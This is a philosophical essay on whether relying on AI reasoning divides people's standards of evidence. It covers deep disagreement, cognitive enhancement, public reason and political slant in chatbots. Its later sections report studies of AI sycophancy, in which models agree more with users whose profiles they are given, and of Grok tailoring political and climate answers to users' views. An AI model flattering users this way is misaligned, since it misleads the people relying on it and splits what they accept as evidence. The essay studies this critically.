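# Whether Relying on AI Reasoning Can Divide People's Standards of Evidence

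## What it means to share a standard of evidence

A standard of evidence is a rule about what counts as a reason to accept a claim, and how much is enough. Criminal courts state theirs as proof beyond reasonable doubt, and drug regulators publish the kinds of trial they want to see. Most people never state theirs, and the rule shows only in what makes them change their minds. People increasingly accept or reject a claim because an artificial intelligence (AI) system reasoned about it, and some claims now rest on reasoning that few people, or none, can follow. Fragmentation is the loss of any standard that both sides of a dispute would accept as settling it. This could happen if some people take AI reasoning as settling a question and others do not.

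*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a paper on the norms that should govern how AI systems form and express beliefs, describes systems that already evaluate claims and assign credibility. It uses words like "belief" and "reasoning" for how these systems respond, and leaves open whether they have minds. Whether relying on AI divides people's standards of evidence depends on how people treat the systems' answers, so answering that question doesn't require deciding whether the systems have minds either.

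### A test for sharing one

Two people share a standard of evidence for a given kind of claim if there is some finding that both would accept as settling it, including whichever of them turns out to be wrong. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 1985) gives the example of two baseball fans who disagree about which of two players hit more triples last year and settle it by checking the record book. Record books do contain mistakes, and a fan can point one out, but if one fan refused to trust record books in general, the other would see no point in arguing with that fan.

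More is at stake in the claim that a new heart drug lowers mortality. Suppose researchers gave the drug to 5,000 patients picked at random and a dummy pill to 5,000 others, and after three years 320 (6.4%) of the first group and 400 (8%) of the second had died. If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about two in a thousand such trials. Ruth reads the trial, checks how the researchers assigned patients and counted deaths, and concludes that the drug works. Daniel asks an AI whether the drug lowers mortality, gets a yes, and believes it.

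Under this test, people can share a standard while requiring different amounts of evidence. If Ruth accepts one trial of this size and a stricter colleague wants three, they still share a standard, because a run of good trials would satisfy both. They don't share one if no evidence could satisfy the colleague. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), which concerns AI systems' reports about their own inner states, describes a legitimate sceptic as someone who welcomes being told what would count as evidence and updates when it arrives. It contrasts this with an "epistemic immune system", habits that generate a new objection each time someone answers the last one. The test therefore works best when both people name the finding that would satisfy them before anyone looks for it.

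### Judging the claim and judging the source

What Ruth did is direct evaluation: she judged the claim by examining the evidence and reasoning for it. Daniel relied on source evaluation, judging the claim by how reliable he takes its source to be, without following the reasoning. His position is also one of epistemic dependence, which means believing something because others have the reasons for it when one lacks those reasons oneself. (Whether an AI can count among the "others" is part of what people disagree about. The researchers who ran the trial certainly can.)

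Ruth also takes some things on trust, so the contrast is not sharp. She never met the patients, so she relies on the researchers' death counts, and she may have learned the formula for chance results from a textbook without working through the proof. Everyone can evaluate only some of the evidence directly, and the philosophers John Hardwig, Alvin Goldman and Neil Levy have all written about when it is reasonable to trust experts for the rest. People do usually want more than a verdict. Lynch observes in *Truth and Freedom* that patients expect a doctor to give at least some reasons for a medicine in terms they can understand. An AI can give reasons too. If Daniel asks why the drug works, he will get a clear paragraph about the trial, and he may follow every sentence of it. But he has examined only a summary of the trial, and he takes its accuracy on trust.

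None of this divides Ruth from Daniel. They reached the same belief by different routes, which happens all the time.

### Different beliefs, different sources, different standards

Talk of people "living in different realities" covers at least three conditions, and only one of them is fragmentation in the full sense.

People can hold different beliefs while sharing both sources and standards. Suppose Daniel last asked his question before the trial came out, and still thinks the drug is useless. Ruth tells him about the trial, he looks at it or asks again, and he changes his mind. *What is Deep Disagreement?* (Ranalli, 2018) gives a similar example, in which Johnny thinks a restaurant bill is $20, Maria thinks it is $22, and Johnny corrects himself once she shows him the bill. Much disagreement is like this, including some that goes on for years because nobody produces the evidence that would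 settle it.

People can also trust different sources while sharing a standard. Suppose Ruth relies on a medical journal and Daniel on his AI, and this time the AI's answer is that the drug does nothing. If Daniel trusts the AI because its answers about medicines have tended to match what trials found, he is ultimately relying on trials. He and Ruth then share a standard, because both hold their sources answerable to trial results. Daniel will give way if he is shown that the AI's answer got the death counts backwards, and Ruth will give way if the journal withdraws the paper because someone invented the data.

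Suppose instead that Daniel takes the AI's verdict as final, and when a trial conflicts with it he concludes that the trial went wrong, perhaps in some way no human could spot. Ruth gives the AI's verdict no weight unless she can check the reasoning behind it. Neither accepts the evidence that would settle the question for the other. A trial that agreed with the AI's answer would satisfy them both, but only by luck, since Ruth would be relying on the trial and Daniel on the AI. This difference in what they accept as evidence is fragmentation. It can exist even while they agree about every drug on the market, and become apparent only when a trial and the AI's answer conflict.

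Daniel's approach may be reasonable, because an AI might be better than any reader at catching flawed trials. If it is, he will end up with more true beliefs about medicines than Ruth. Two people can both be careful and consistent without accepting any of the same findings.

The last case differs from the one before it in what would make Daniel stop trusting the AI. That can be hard to tell from outside, even from what people say. Ruth and Daniel might both say that people should believe the most reliable source, but disagree about what makes a source reliable. In *Varieties of Deep Epistemic Disagreement*, Smith and Lynch treat disputes over how to give content to a general norm like this as one variety of deep disagreement, so agreement on the norm's wording is weak evidence of a shared standard. Hostility is also weak evidence that people's standards differ. In *Deep disagreement and deep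 conflict*, Almagro (2024) argues that most political arguments go nowhere because of what he calls deep conflict rather than deep disagreement.

### Deep disagreement

A deep disagreement is a dispute in which the parties also disagree about which methods or sources could resolve it. Fogelin, who introduced the idea, thought that an ordinary argument rests on many shared beliefs, preferences and procedures that nobody mentions. Even insults depend on them. To call a man pig-headed is to say that he is resisting reasons whose force he would recognise if he had less of a stake in the matter. Without this shared background, people have nothing to appeal to when they argue. Fogelin therefore held that the conditions for having an argument do not exist in a deep disagreement, which is a stronger claim than that some arguments never end.

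His main examples are moral. He wrote that both sides in the dispute over affirmative action quotas might accept all the history and statistics and still disagree, because one side assumes that only individuals can have moral claims and the other assumes that groups can have them too. He also borrowed a case closer to Daniel's from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a people consult an oracle where others would consult a physicist. Physicists can give them reasons, but the reasons run out, and "at the end of reasons comes persuasion."

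For factual claims like the one about the drug, the work of the philosopher Michael Lynch fits better. Lynch writes about epistemic principles, meaning principles about what it is rational to believe or which methods are reliable. Some are fundamental, in the sense that nobody can defend them without relying on them. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, show this with eyesight and the other senses. To prove that my senses are reliable I might list many things they have told me, note that those things were true, and infer a good record. But I know that those things were true only because I looked. Lynch and Silva turn the difficulty into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

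1. I can defend a fundamental principle against a challenger only by giving the challenger a reason for it.
2. Giving a reason means showing the challenger that the principle is true, from premises the challenger could recognise as reasons.
3. Only circular arguments can show that a fundamental principle is true.
4. A circular argument gives no reason to someone who is openly doubting the principle.
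5. So nobody can defend a fundamental principle once someone challenges it.

My senses may be perfectly reliable, and I may even know that they are, but I cannot demonstrate it to someone who rejects them. A recurring example in this literature is the creationist who dates the Earth by scripture and the neighbour who dates it by the fossil record. Each can defend their basic method only by using it. In *Truth and Freedom*, Lynch explains why this should concern people other than philosophers. People often have to decide together what to do, such as whether a health service should buy a drug, and they cannot choose by vote which methods are reliable.

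How much of this applies to AI depends on whether an AI can be anyone's *basic* method. Daniel's reasoning is circular if he tests the AI by asking it how often it is right, but he doesn't need to do that, since people can count deaths without an AI. Lynch and Silva define a deep epistemic disagreement as one in which a person has no independent principle for showing that the disputed principle is reliable. For most drug claims, an independent check on the AI does exist. Daniel's trust becomes basic in Lynch's sense only if he lets the AI overrule every such check, or if nobody can check the claim in any other way, and Lynch's argument is strongest in the second case.

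### How much disputants still share

Philosophers disagree about whether anything rational can be done in these cases. Larry Wright separates two claims in Fogelin's paper: the modest claim that argument cannot settle some disputes, and the radical claim that no rational method can. Ranalli thinks the definition of deep disagreement should not include the radical claim, because whether such disputes can be resolved rationally is an open question. The definition used above leaves that question open.

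The main reply to the radical claim is that people in a dispute nearly always share many lower-level standards. Pritchard (2021), in *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, argues that people whose basic commitments differed completely could not even understand each other, so any two people who can hold a dispute must have some commitments in common. He advises working from this common ground to change the other person's surrounding beliefs, rather than attacking the disputed commitment directly. Over time, the basic commitment may shift with those beliefs, though the other person can change yours in the same way. Lynch partly agrees. He grants that people who distrust science on some subject still use observation and logic everywhere else, but says they dispute which method takes priority on that subject. Fogelin also warned that deep disagreements need not be common,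 and remarked that a man with perfectly mad religious views might be an expert on short-term leases.

The reply looks promising when applied to the drug. Ruth and Daniel agree on what a death is, how to count to 400, and that a source with a record of mistakes deserves less trust. Ruth could propose that they take fifty past questions about medicines that the AI answered before the trials reported, and count how many of its answers held up. If Daniel accepts the exercise, they share a standard for judging the source, even though they share none for the drug itself. But people can have common ground and still be unable to use it to settle the disputed claim. Daniel might agree about deaths and counting and still say that the fifty trials were faulty, not the AI. Pritchard concedes that resolving a deep disagreement may be practically impossible, and for a health service that must decide this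 year, that is nearly as bad as impossible in principle.

Lynch responds by looking for practical reasons where reasons of evidence fail. In *In Praise of Reason* (2012), he imagines people choosing which methods a parallel world should teach and fund, without knowing which methods are reliable there. He expects them to choose observation and logic, because anyone can use these methods and double-check the results. An AI's answer that nobody can double-check would do badly by that measure, however accurate it was. In a review of the book, Dennis Whitcomb doubts that people would choose as Lynch expects, since a devout person might still pick scripture out of respect for God. He adds that a useless method, such as believing every proposition one meets, can be just as open to checking.

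### Four views

People disagree about whether AI will push many people into Daniel's last position. Some expect unequal reasoning ability to divide people, as some come to accept arguments that the rest cannot follow, perhaps through cognitive enhancement (a lasting increase in a person's own mental ability, by drugs, genetics, implants or other means). Others expect division because people will choose AIs that share their politics. But some expect AI to bring people together by giving similar answers to those who now rely on rival sources. Others think people can judge sources whose reasoning they cannot follow, and so can keep sharing standards of evidence without a shared understanding.

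These views differ on questions that evidence can at least partly answer. Do people with different politics get different answers when they ask an AI about the same claim? Does relying on AI make people worse at judging claims for themselves? And can anyone measure the reliability of an AI fact-checker (any AI system that people ask whether a claim is true) in a way that both its admirers and doubters would accept?

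## The view that unequal reasoning ability will divide people

To check the heart drug trial, Ruth needed some arithmetic and a look at how the researchers assigned patients. Other claims take far more. If only some people can do the reasoning behind a claim, they may come to accept things that everyone else has no way to assess, and the two groups may stop recognising the same evidence. Philosophers who write about human enhancement have supplied parts of this worry, and recent work on large language models (the systems behind AI chatbots) has supplied others. At full strength the argument runs:

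1. Only people with enhanced or AI-assisted reasoning can directly evaluate some true claims.
2. Those people come to accept the claims and act on them.
3. Other people cannot evaluate the claims directly.
4. Other people also lack any indirect check that they accept.
5. So no finding would settle these claims for both groups, and their standards of evidence have split.

An indirect check tests a claim, or its source, without following the reasoning. Examples include seeing whether a prediction comes true and looking at the source's past answers. The conclusion applies only to the claims in question, so two groups could split over one theory of disease and still work out a restaurant bill in the usual way.

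### Enhanced people and people who rely on AI

Premise 1 groups together two kinds of people in quite different positions. Cognitive enhancement changes the person who does the evaluating. Someone whose memory and reasoning were greatly improved would understand the argument for a difficult claim, much as Ruth understands the trial. The division would be between people who can understand the argument and people who can't.

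Someone who relies on an AI may understand no more than someone who doesn't. Suppose Daniel's AI works through ten thousand steps and reports that a claim is true, perhaps with a readable summary. Neither Daniel nor his neighbour, who distrusts the AI, can follow the ten thousand steps. Trust in the AI divides them, rather than ability. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko imagined a similar case, in which mathematicians come to accept theorems on the word of a genius whose proofs they cannot check.

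The two cases also differ in what happens when someone objects. An enhanced person can answer an objection from their own understanding, even if the objector can't follow all of the answer. Daniel can only ask the AI again or point to its record. (An AI can also teach. If it explains an argument until Daniel can go through every step himself, then for that claim he ends up where an enhanced person would be.)

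### How small differences in ability grow

Premise 1 is plausible in both a strong and a modest form. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) argues from the evolution of intelligence that human cognitive capabilities are extraordinarily limited. It asks whether human mathematics is deeply limited too, since people ultimately formulate it in human language. If human mathematics is limited in this way, there may be truths that no unenhanced person could grasp in any amount of time. The argument requires only the modest form, which is that a claim is out of reach for practical purposes if checking it takes more accuracy than a person has, even when every step is simple.

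A small difference in accuracy on each step can become a large difference in people's ability to evaluate a long argument. Suppose an argument has 400 steps, and a checker judges each one independently, with the same chance *p* of being right each time. The chance of judging every step correctly is *p*⁴⁰⁰. A checker who is right on 99.9% of steps would get through the whole argument without error 67% of the time, while one who is right on 99% would do so less than 2% of the time. The difference between these two people would be hard to notice on a single step and modest on a ten-step argument (99% against 90%).

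The weaker checker mainly has trouble with good arguments. If one step is bad, they will still spot it 99 times in 100. But they will also mistake about four sound steps for flawed ones, so they will find "flaws" in both good and bad arguments.

Rechecking closes much of the gap. Suppose the weaker checker judges every step three times, makes independent mistakes each time, and goes with the majority judgment. The error rate per step falls from one in a hundred to about three in ten thousand, and the chance of getting all 400 steps right rises to 89%, higher than the stronger checker's chance in a single pass. Three people of the weaker checker's ability could get the same result by each checking every step once.

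Splitting a 400-step argument among forty people helps because each person has time to recheck their ten steps, and because each stretch can go to someone who knows that kind of reasoning well. Without those advantages it wouldn't help, since if each step has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 400 are right is under 2% however they are divided. Even with them, each person takes the other 390 steps on trust, which is source evaluation, so nobody has evaluated the whole argument.

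These remedies work against slips, but much less well when the weaker checker lacks some concept and so misjudges the same steps every time. If half of the errors are like this, each step has a 0.5% chance of a mistake that recurs on every pass, and no amount of rechecking can raise the chance of a clean result above about 13%. So patience can make up for lower ability when an argument is long and its steps are easy, but not when a short argument rests on an idea that some people are unable to learn.

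Premise 3, that other people can't evaluate the claims, also implies a sharper division between people than there would be. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* points out that mental capacities vary continuously, both across a population and over one person's life. People in the middle could follow part of the most able people's reasoning and explain some of it to others.

### What philosophers of enhancement expect

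Nobody has yet enhanced people enough to create such a gap. *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?* (Mihailov and Dragomir, 2018) reviews the evidence on two drugs that people take to think better. Modafinil helps the memory and planning of people who are short of sleep, but in rested people many studies find no effect and a few find harm. Reviewers found that methylphenidate did not significantly improve attention or the ability to plan and control one's thinking. The philosophical literature is mostly about much larger changes that may never happen.

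Daniel Wikler asks whether equal civil liberties presuppose roughly equal mental ability. He notes that people have never been equally able, and that egalitarians defend equal civic status for all *competent* adults. Courts may already stop people they judge incompetent from voting, managing their money or moving about freely. Wikler then imagines a large enhanced population whose mental ability is as far above ordinary people's as ordinary people's is above that of those whom courts now judge incompetent. He asks whether the enhanced could restrict the rest for their own good.

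Whether unequal reasoning ability will divide people depends partly on what makes someone competent. If competence is a threshold, anyone who can manage their own life is competent, however clever other people are. But the threshold may depend on a person's surroundings. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Future Incompetence*, Wikler observes that people with mild intellectual disabilities may not seem slow on certain farms, but become so when they move to the city, where the majority has arranged life to suit itself. An enhanced majority might likewise create contracts and medical choices that ordinary people couldn't handle safely. Wikler asks whether the enhanced would then be entitled to take away other people's rights, and answers "In a word: yes," though he means only in some circumstances.

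Letting the enhanced judge competence would create a problem for standards of evidence. If they tell an ordinary person that he can no longer manage his affairs, and he can't understand their reasons, he can't tell whether the judgement is sound or self-serving. *Future Incompetence* asks people who favour paternalism now whether they would accept the rule of future people with greatly enhanced minds. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*, a reply to Wikler, argues that classical liberalism blocks his conclusion. Under classical liberalism, competent people may restrict the liberties of the incompetent, but the enhanced may not restrict those of people with normal abilities. This would protect ordinary people's liberties but wouldn't give them a way to assess what the enhanced believe.

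Nicholas Agar is more pessimistic. He accepts some moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond what is now humanly possible. In *Humanity's End*, he warns that radically enhancing only some humans could lead to tyranny over the rest. He also thinks radical enhancement might create beings with a higher moral status than persons, and that ordinary people's failure to imagine such a status is weak evidence against it. When a standard depends on a mental capacity, he writes, "those who do not satisfy it are typically unable to properly understand it." He compares this with mathematics, where ability seems to have no upper limit.

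Mihailov and Dragomir reply that Agar has no good evidence for the higher status. Agar reasons from the known statuses of rocks, animals and persons to an unknown fourth, but they argue that observing some types of thing is no evidence for a different type that nobody can describe. This objection is weaker against the argument about evidence, because people can often state a claim that they can't evaluate. Anyone can understand the claim that a drug will lower deaths from heart disease without following the chemistry behind it.

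Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg take a more favourable view. They accept that evolution has produced a complicated system which careless changes could damage, so they propose asking of every enhancement why, if it is so good, people haven't already evolved that way. They think some proposals can answer this question, because evolution may have faced trade-offs that no longer apply, favoured things other than what people value, or been unable to reach a good design. For example, a brain that used more energy might have been a disadvantage when food was scarce but an advantage now. People would therefore judge enhancements case by case. Bostrom and Roache, in *Smart Policy*, recommend that public policy protect and improve the thinking of institutions as well as individuals. If that worked, the gap might stay fairly small, because people who couldn't evaluate a claim themselves might still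 belong to, or be served by, institutions that could.

### Why the missing check matters most

Some people can already evaluate claims that others can't. Most passengers can't assess the calculations behind an aircraft wing, but they don't conclude that engineers have different standards of evidence, because they know that planes fly. The first three premises are already true of every specialised science, mostly without causing a split, so the argument depends mostly on premise 4.

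Agar's own account of enhanced science supports this. As Brennan (2023) describes it in *Weak transhumanism*, radically enhanced scientists reach conclusions that unenhanced scientists can't understand. The unenhanced lose the satisfaction of understanding the new science, which is a real loss, but they still recognise its authority, so they haven't lost a shared standard. Brennan thinks people could avoid such losses through many enhancements over generations, each modest compared with where the person started. That would keep adjacent generations close enough to explain things to each other, but it would do less for families who refused every enhancement.

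Premise 2 also counts against premise 4. When people act on a claim, there are usually results, and others can often see them. Suppose enhanced chemists predict, from reasoning nobody else can follow, that a new molecule will halve deaths from heart failure. If they want patients to take it, they can run a trial, which Ruth can read without needing to understand the chemistry.

This doesn't work for some claims. A policy's effects may not appear for fifty years. Its defenders may say that it prevented a disaster, in which case their evidence is that no disaster happened. Some theorems have no practical use. The argument is strongest for claims like these, especially when people must act before they can see any results.

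Premise 4 can also be true because people reject the checks that exist. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines how this might happen in a liberal democracy where genetic enhancements are safe, effective, affordable and voluntary, but many people distrust the government, companies and scientists. Many of them refuse the enhancements, as many people refused mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 after hundreds of millions of others had taken them safely. They keep refusing even though they can see their neighbours benefiting. Over time, the people who accept enhancement become healthier and more intelligent, and those who refuse fall behind.

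In this story, distrust leads to the gap in ability. The argument usually runs the other way, but I think this order is more believable. Bognar also shows how the dispute could become harder to settle. On one theory of justice, whether society owes the refusers compensation depends on whether it was reasonable to expect them to choose differently. The two sides disagree about that, and Bognar concludes that they are at a stalemate.

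### Laws that rest on reasoning few can follow

A split would do the most damage among people who have to live under the same laws. Public justification is the idea that a state should base its laws on reasons that the people subject to them could accept. John Rawls, the philosopher most associated with this idea, thought that citizens need shared guidelines of inquiry as well as shared principles of justice. These guidelines are common rules of evidence and ways of reasoning that let citizens tell whether a principle applies to a particular case. He allowed citizens to draw on common sense and on the uncontroversial methods and conclusions of science.

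Suppose a government closes a thousand wells because enhanced scientists predict that the water will cause cancers in thirty years. The farmers who depend on the wells can't follow the analysis, and there are no cancers to count yet. Whether the government has justified the closure to them depends on how much the farmers must share with the scientists. *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism’s Accessibility Requirement* sets out three answers, using a classification by the philosopher Kevin Vallier:

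- *Shareability*: everyone must be able to accept the reason as their own. The farmers can't, so the closure fails.
- *Accessibility*: people must share the standards of reasoning behind the reason, but need not accept the reason itself. The closure passes if the farmers accept the standards by which the scientists judged the water.
- *Intelligibility*: it is enough that others can see why the reason counts for those who hold it, by those people's own standards. The scientists' reason passes easily, but the farmers still need some reason of their own to support the closure.

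Fragmentation would destroy something close to accessibility. If the farmers and scientists share no standard for judging claims about the water, no argument about it is accessible to both groups.

*Against Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* (Vallier 2011) rejects the requirement, which it describes as the demand that public reasons be open to criticism and that reasonable people be able to evaluate them. Vallier objects, among other things, that it admits far more than its defenders intend, including many religious reasons. The same looseness would admit a good deal of AI reasoning. For example, farmers could evaluate the reason "The AI predicts cancers, and its past predictions about water have held up" by ordinary standards, without following the analysis. If defenders tightened the requirement so that citizens had to follow the analysis, they would also exclude much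 of today's science.

*Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* defends a position between these, in which accessibility can exclude religious reasons but still admit many more scientific reasons than shareability does. Vallier prefers intelligibility, which lets citizens support the same law for different reasons. That would help only if the farmers had their own reason to want the wells closed, such as saving groundwater.

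### Relying on AI without understanding

Radical enhancement is speculative, but people already rely on AI. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that this reliance can give people true beliefs without an important kind of knowledge. The argument depends on the difference between reliabilist justification and reflective knowledge. On a reliabilist view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know why the process works. Reflective knowledge also requires the believer to have access to the reasons for the belief and to be aware of how reliable its source is. Hila's example is the existence of transfinite numbers, which are infinite numbers of different sizes. A person who works through the proof that they exist has reflective knowledge, but a person who accepts them because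 mathematicians have a proof does not.

Hila accepts that people rely on reasoning they haven't done themselves, as long as they apply the highest standards in their own field and keep an eye on the reliability of their sources elsewhere. Commuters who cross a bridge rely on engineers, and engineers rely on equations that others proved. On Hila's account, language models can also reliably pass on what people have already reasoned out. The danger comes when the people who are supposed to understand the reasons, such as the engineers, leave the reasoning to AI as well. They may lose the habit of understanding (experiments can test whether this happens), and the models will have less sound human reasoning to draw on. Hila allows that the process might correct itself, since a shortage of reliable knowledge would give people new incentives to reason.

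Part of this account is out of date, because AI systems now do more than pass on what people have established. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), for instance, the community behind Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, certified a proof of that conjecture about prime numbers. A mathematician at Anthropic had found the proof with the company's AI. Results like this strengthen Hila's worry. If people had already worked out everything an AI transmits, a doubter could in principle trace any claim back to someone who understood it. With a new result, there may be no such person. Hila holds that an AI's new hypotheses count as knowledge only once people can explain them, but someone else might accept a result as soon as a program had checked it. The two could agree about every step the program took and still have different standards of evidence.

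Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) go further in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that language models don't evaluate claims at all. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. They describe this as a random walk through a network of possible texts. They argue that this process distinguishes likely continuations from unlikely ones, but not true ones from false ones, and that more data only improves the estimates of likelihood. They contrast this with human judgement at seven points, including causal reasoning and the ability to notice one's own uncertainty. Users, they say, end up with a feeling of knowing "without the labor of judgment", even when the answers are accurate.

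The description of the walk doesn't establish as much as they conclude from it. Almost any process that produces text one word at a time, including a person typing, fits the description if the whole text so far counts as the current position. What matters is how the process arrives at the probabilities. To give a high probability to the right answer of a long sum that nobody has written down before, a system may have to do something equivalent to the sum. The claim that models can't withhold judgement has a similar weakness. A model must always produce some output, but the output can be "I don't know". People can measure whether it gives that answer on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

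The claim is weaker for AI systems as people use them in 2026. These systems write programs, run them, read the error messages and try again. They can also submit a proof to the proof checker Lean, which rejects an invalid step however plausible it looks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that outside mechanisms can constrain a model, but they consider tools and document searches partial remedies that may make answers more convincing without making the system any more knowing. Lean is much more than a partial remedy when the question is whether a formal proof is valid. Someone relying on the proof has little reason to care whether the model or the checker evaluated it. Their claim holds up better for questions that no program can test, such as whether a historian has read a treaty correctly or whether a forecast for 2060 is sound.

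Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claims about users don't depend on how the models work. People tend to take fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy. In a mock trial they cite, jurors found the more confident witnesses more credible and more expert. Daniel may read a clear summary of a ten-thousand-step argument and believe he has followed the argument itself. He might then put his neighbour's doubts down to a lack of ability, when neither of them has evaluated the argument and they differ only in whom they trust. In another study the paper cites, people at first believed a very confident eyewitness over a cautious one, and began to discount misplaced confidence only with experience. Daniel could learn to do the same with an AI, but only on questions where he eventually finds out whether it was right.

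## The view that people will choose AIs that share their politics

Two people who reason equally well can still come to rely on AIs that answer the same question differently. People who hold this view think each person's politics will determine which AI they trust. Their argument applies even to facts that are easy to check, such as how many people a country deported last year. If two sides use AIs that give different figures, and each side regards the other's AI as propaganda, looking up the number won't end the dispute.

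Relying on AI could divide people's standards of evidence in four ways. People could choose an AI they find congenial, the AI could adapt to what it learns about them, its owner or a government could influence what it tells everyone, and each side could learn to dismiss the AI that the other side uses. The first three change what people hear, but only the fourth changes what they would accept as settling a question. Whether AI divides standards of evidence therefore depends mostly on whether the first three lead to the fourth.

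### Congenial AIs and agreeable answers

People already choose newspapers and friends partly for their politics, a habit social scientists call selective exposure (C. Thi Nguyen, *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*). The habit seems to extend to AI. In an experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), 88.8% of liberals picked a left-leaning chatbot over a right-leaning one, and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Companies can also compete for such users. According to Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), the leaders of Elon Musk's company xAI presented Grok as an alternative to assistants they considered too "woke".

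The second mechanism, sycophancy, could work even if everyone used the same product. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear, and it may get worse when the AI knows more about them. Many assistants store notes on a user and give them to the model with each new question. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit agreement with something the model should correct or qualify. When they added a one-paragraph profile of the supposed sender, unwarranted agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The senders were fictional, so the results measure how sensitive the models are to a profile, not how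 often this happens in ordinary use. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored profiles to more agreement, though with exceptions.

Timoneda studied politics directly, in 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. The scripted users revealed their views in small talk and then asked a question. When asked whether abortion should be legal, GPT-5.5 gave answers that averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative users, on a scale from 0 (never) to 10 (always). Abortion is mostly a question of values, so the two groups could get different answers without getting different evidence. Climate change is a better test of whether the evidence differs. Four of the six systems told sceptics almost exactly what they told everyone else. Grok 4.3 scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when the user had revealed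 nothing, but 6.8 when the user was a strong sceptic. Its answers on gun control also varied with the user's views on abortion, although the user hadn't mentioned guns.

### What owners and governments have changed

Grok is also the clearest case of a system whose political answers changed while its owner had stated political aims. In May 2025 it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, and started to publish those instructions. Timoneda later ran the same abortion script on two releases, Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. When Grok 3 took a position, it leaned towards the user's side, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still did this for strong conservatives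 (0.8) but not for strong liberals, for whom its answers averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. If refusals are counted as neutral, both releases average close to 5 and the change is hidden. Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended the change.

xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025. It is an online encyclopaedia with articles generated by Grok, and Musk promoted it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. A user who checks Grok's answer against Grokipedia may think that two sources agree. Nguyen describes the same mistake with an example from Wittgenstein, in which a reader goes through a stack of identical newspapers and takes each copy as further confirmation of the headline.

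President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, giving priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. This exception would allow much of the user-pleasing that Timoneda measured.

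The two principles can also conflict. The order lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of an ideology that distorts AI, but social scientists study both. If a model summarises that research, one official may consider the summary truthful and another ideological, and the order gives them no way to decide who is right.

The order directly covers only federal purchases, and it advises hesitation about regulating models on the private market. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the guidance from the White House budget office, mostly requires vendors to hand over documents, such as usage policies and summaries of how they trained and tested the model. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, and for any changes a vendor made to comply with another government's rules. The General Services Administration,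 which buys for much of the government, then cut most of the "unbiased AI principles" wording from its contract clause. But it kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", as Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people could disagree widely about what counts as ideological. The Pentagon issued its own contract templates that October, and its buyers must comply with the White House directives, as Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. So the government now has a way to press developers on political content, but these documents don't show that it has changed any model's answers. A developer could satisfy the terms by making a separate government version or by altering the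 model that everybody uses.

China regulates what AI systems tell the public. According to Timoneda's summary, its Interim Measures for generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values" and bar content that endangers national unity. In January 2025, reporters found that the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot wouldn't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. But DeepSeek had made the model free to download, and within weeks the American company Perplexity had retrained a copy to answer such questions and named it R1 1776. A slant on one subject also doesn't necessarily spread to others. A later DeepSeek model was among the four in Timoneda's experiment that gave climate sceptics the same answers as everyone else.

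### Missing voices and distrusted voices

Whether any of this divides standards of evidence depends on whether people end up in what Nguyen calls an epistemic bubble or an echo chamber. In an epistemic bubble, some relevant voices have been left out, so people don't hear them. In an echo chamber, people may hear those voices but have learned to distrust them. They trust insiders much more than outsiders, and the beliefs they must share to belong include reasons for doing so.

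Choosing an AI that shares one's politics produces a bubble, and so does sycophancy. A conservative who only asks a conservative AI may never come across the best liberal argument about taxes, even if nobody planned it. An owner or state that configures an AI also produces a bubble if it only removes material, as when a chatbot won't discuss a massacre. If it makes the AI disparage rival sources, it helps build an echo chamber. The fourth mechanism, in which each side learns to dismiss the other's AI, produces an echo chamber directly.

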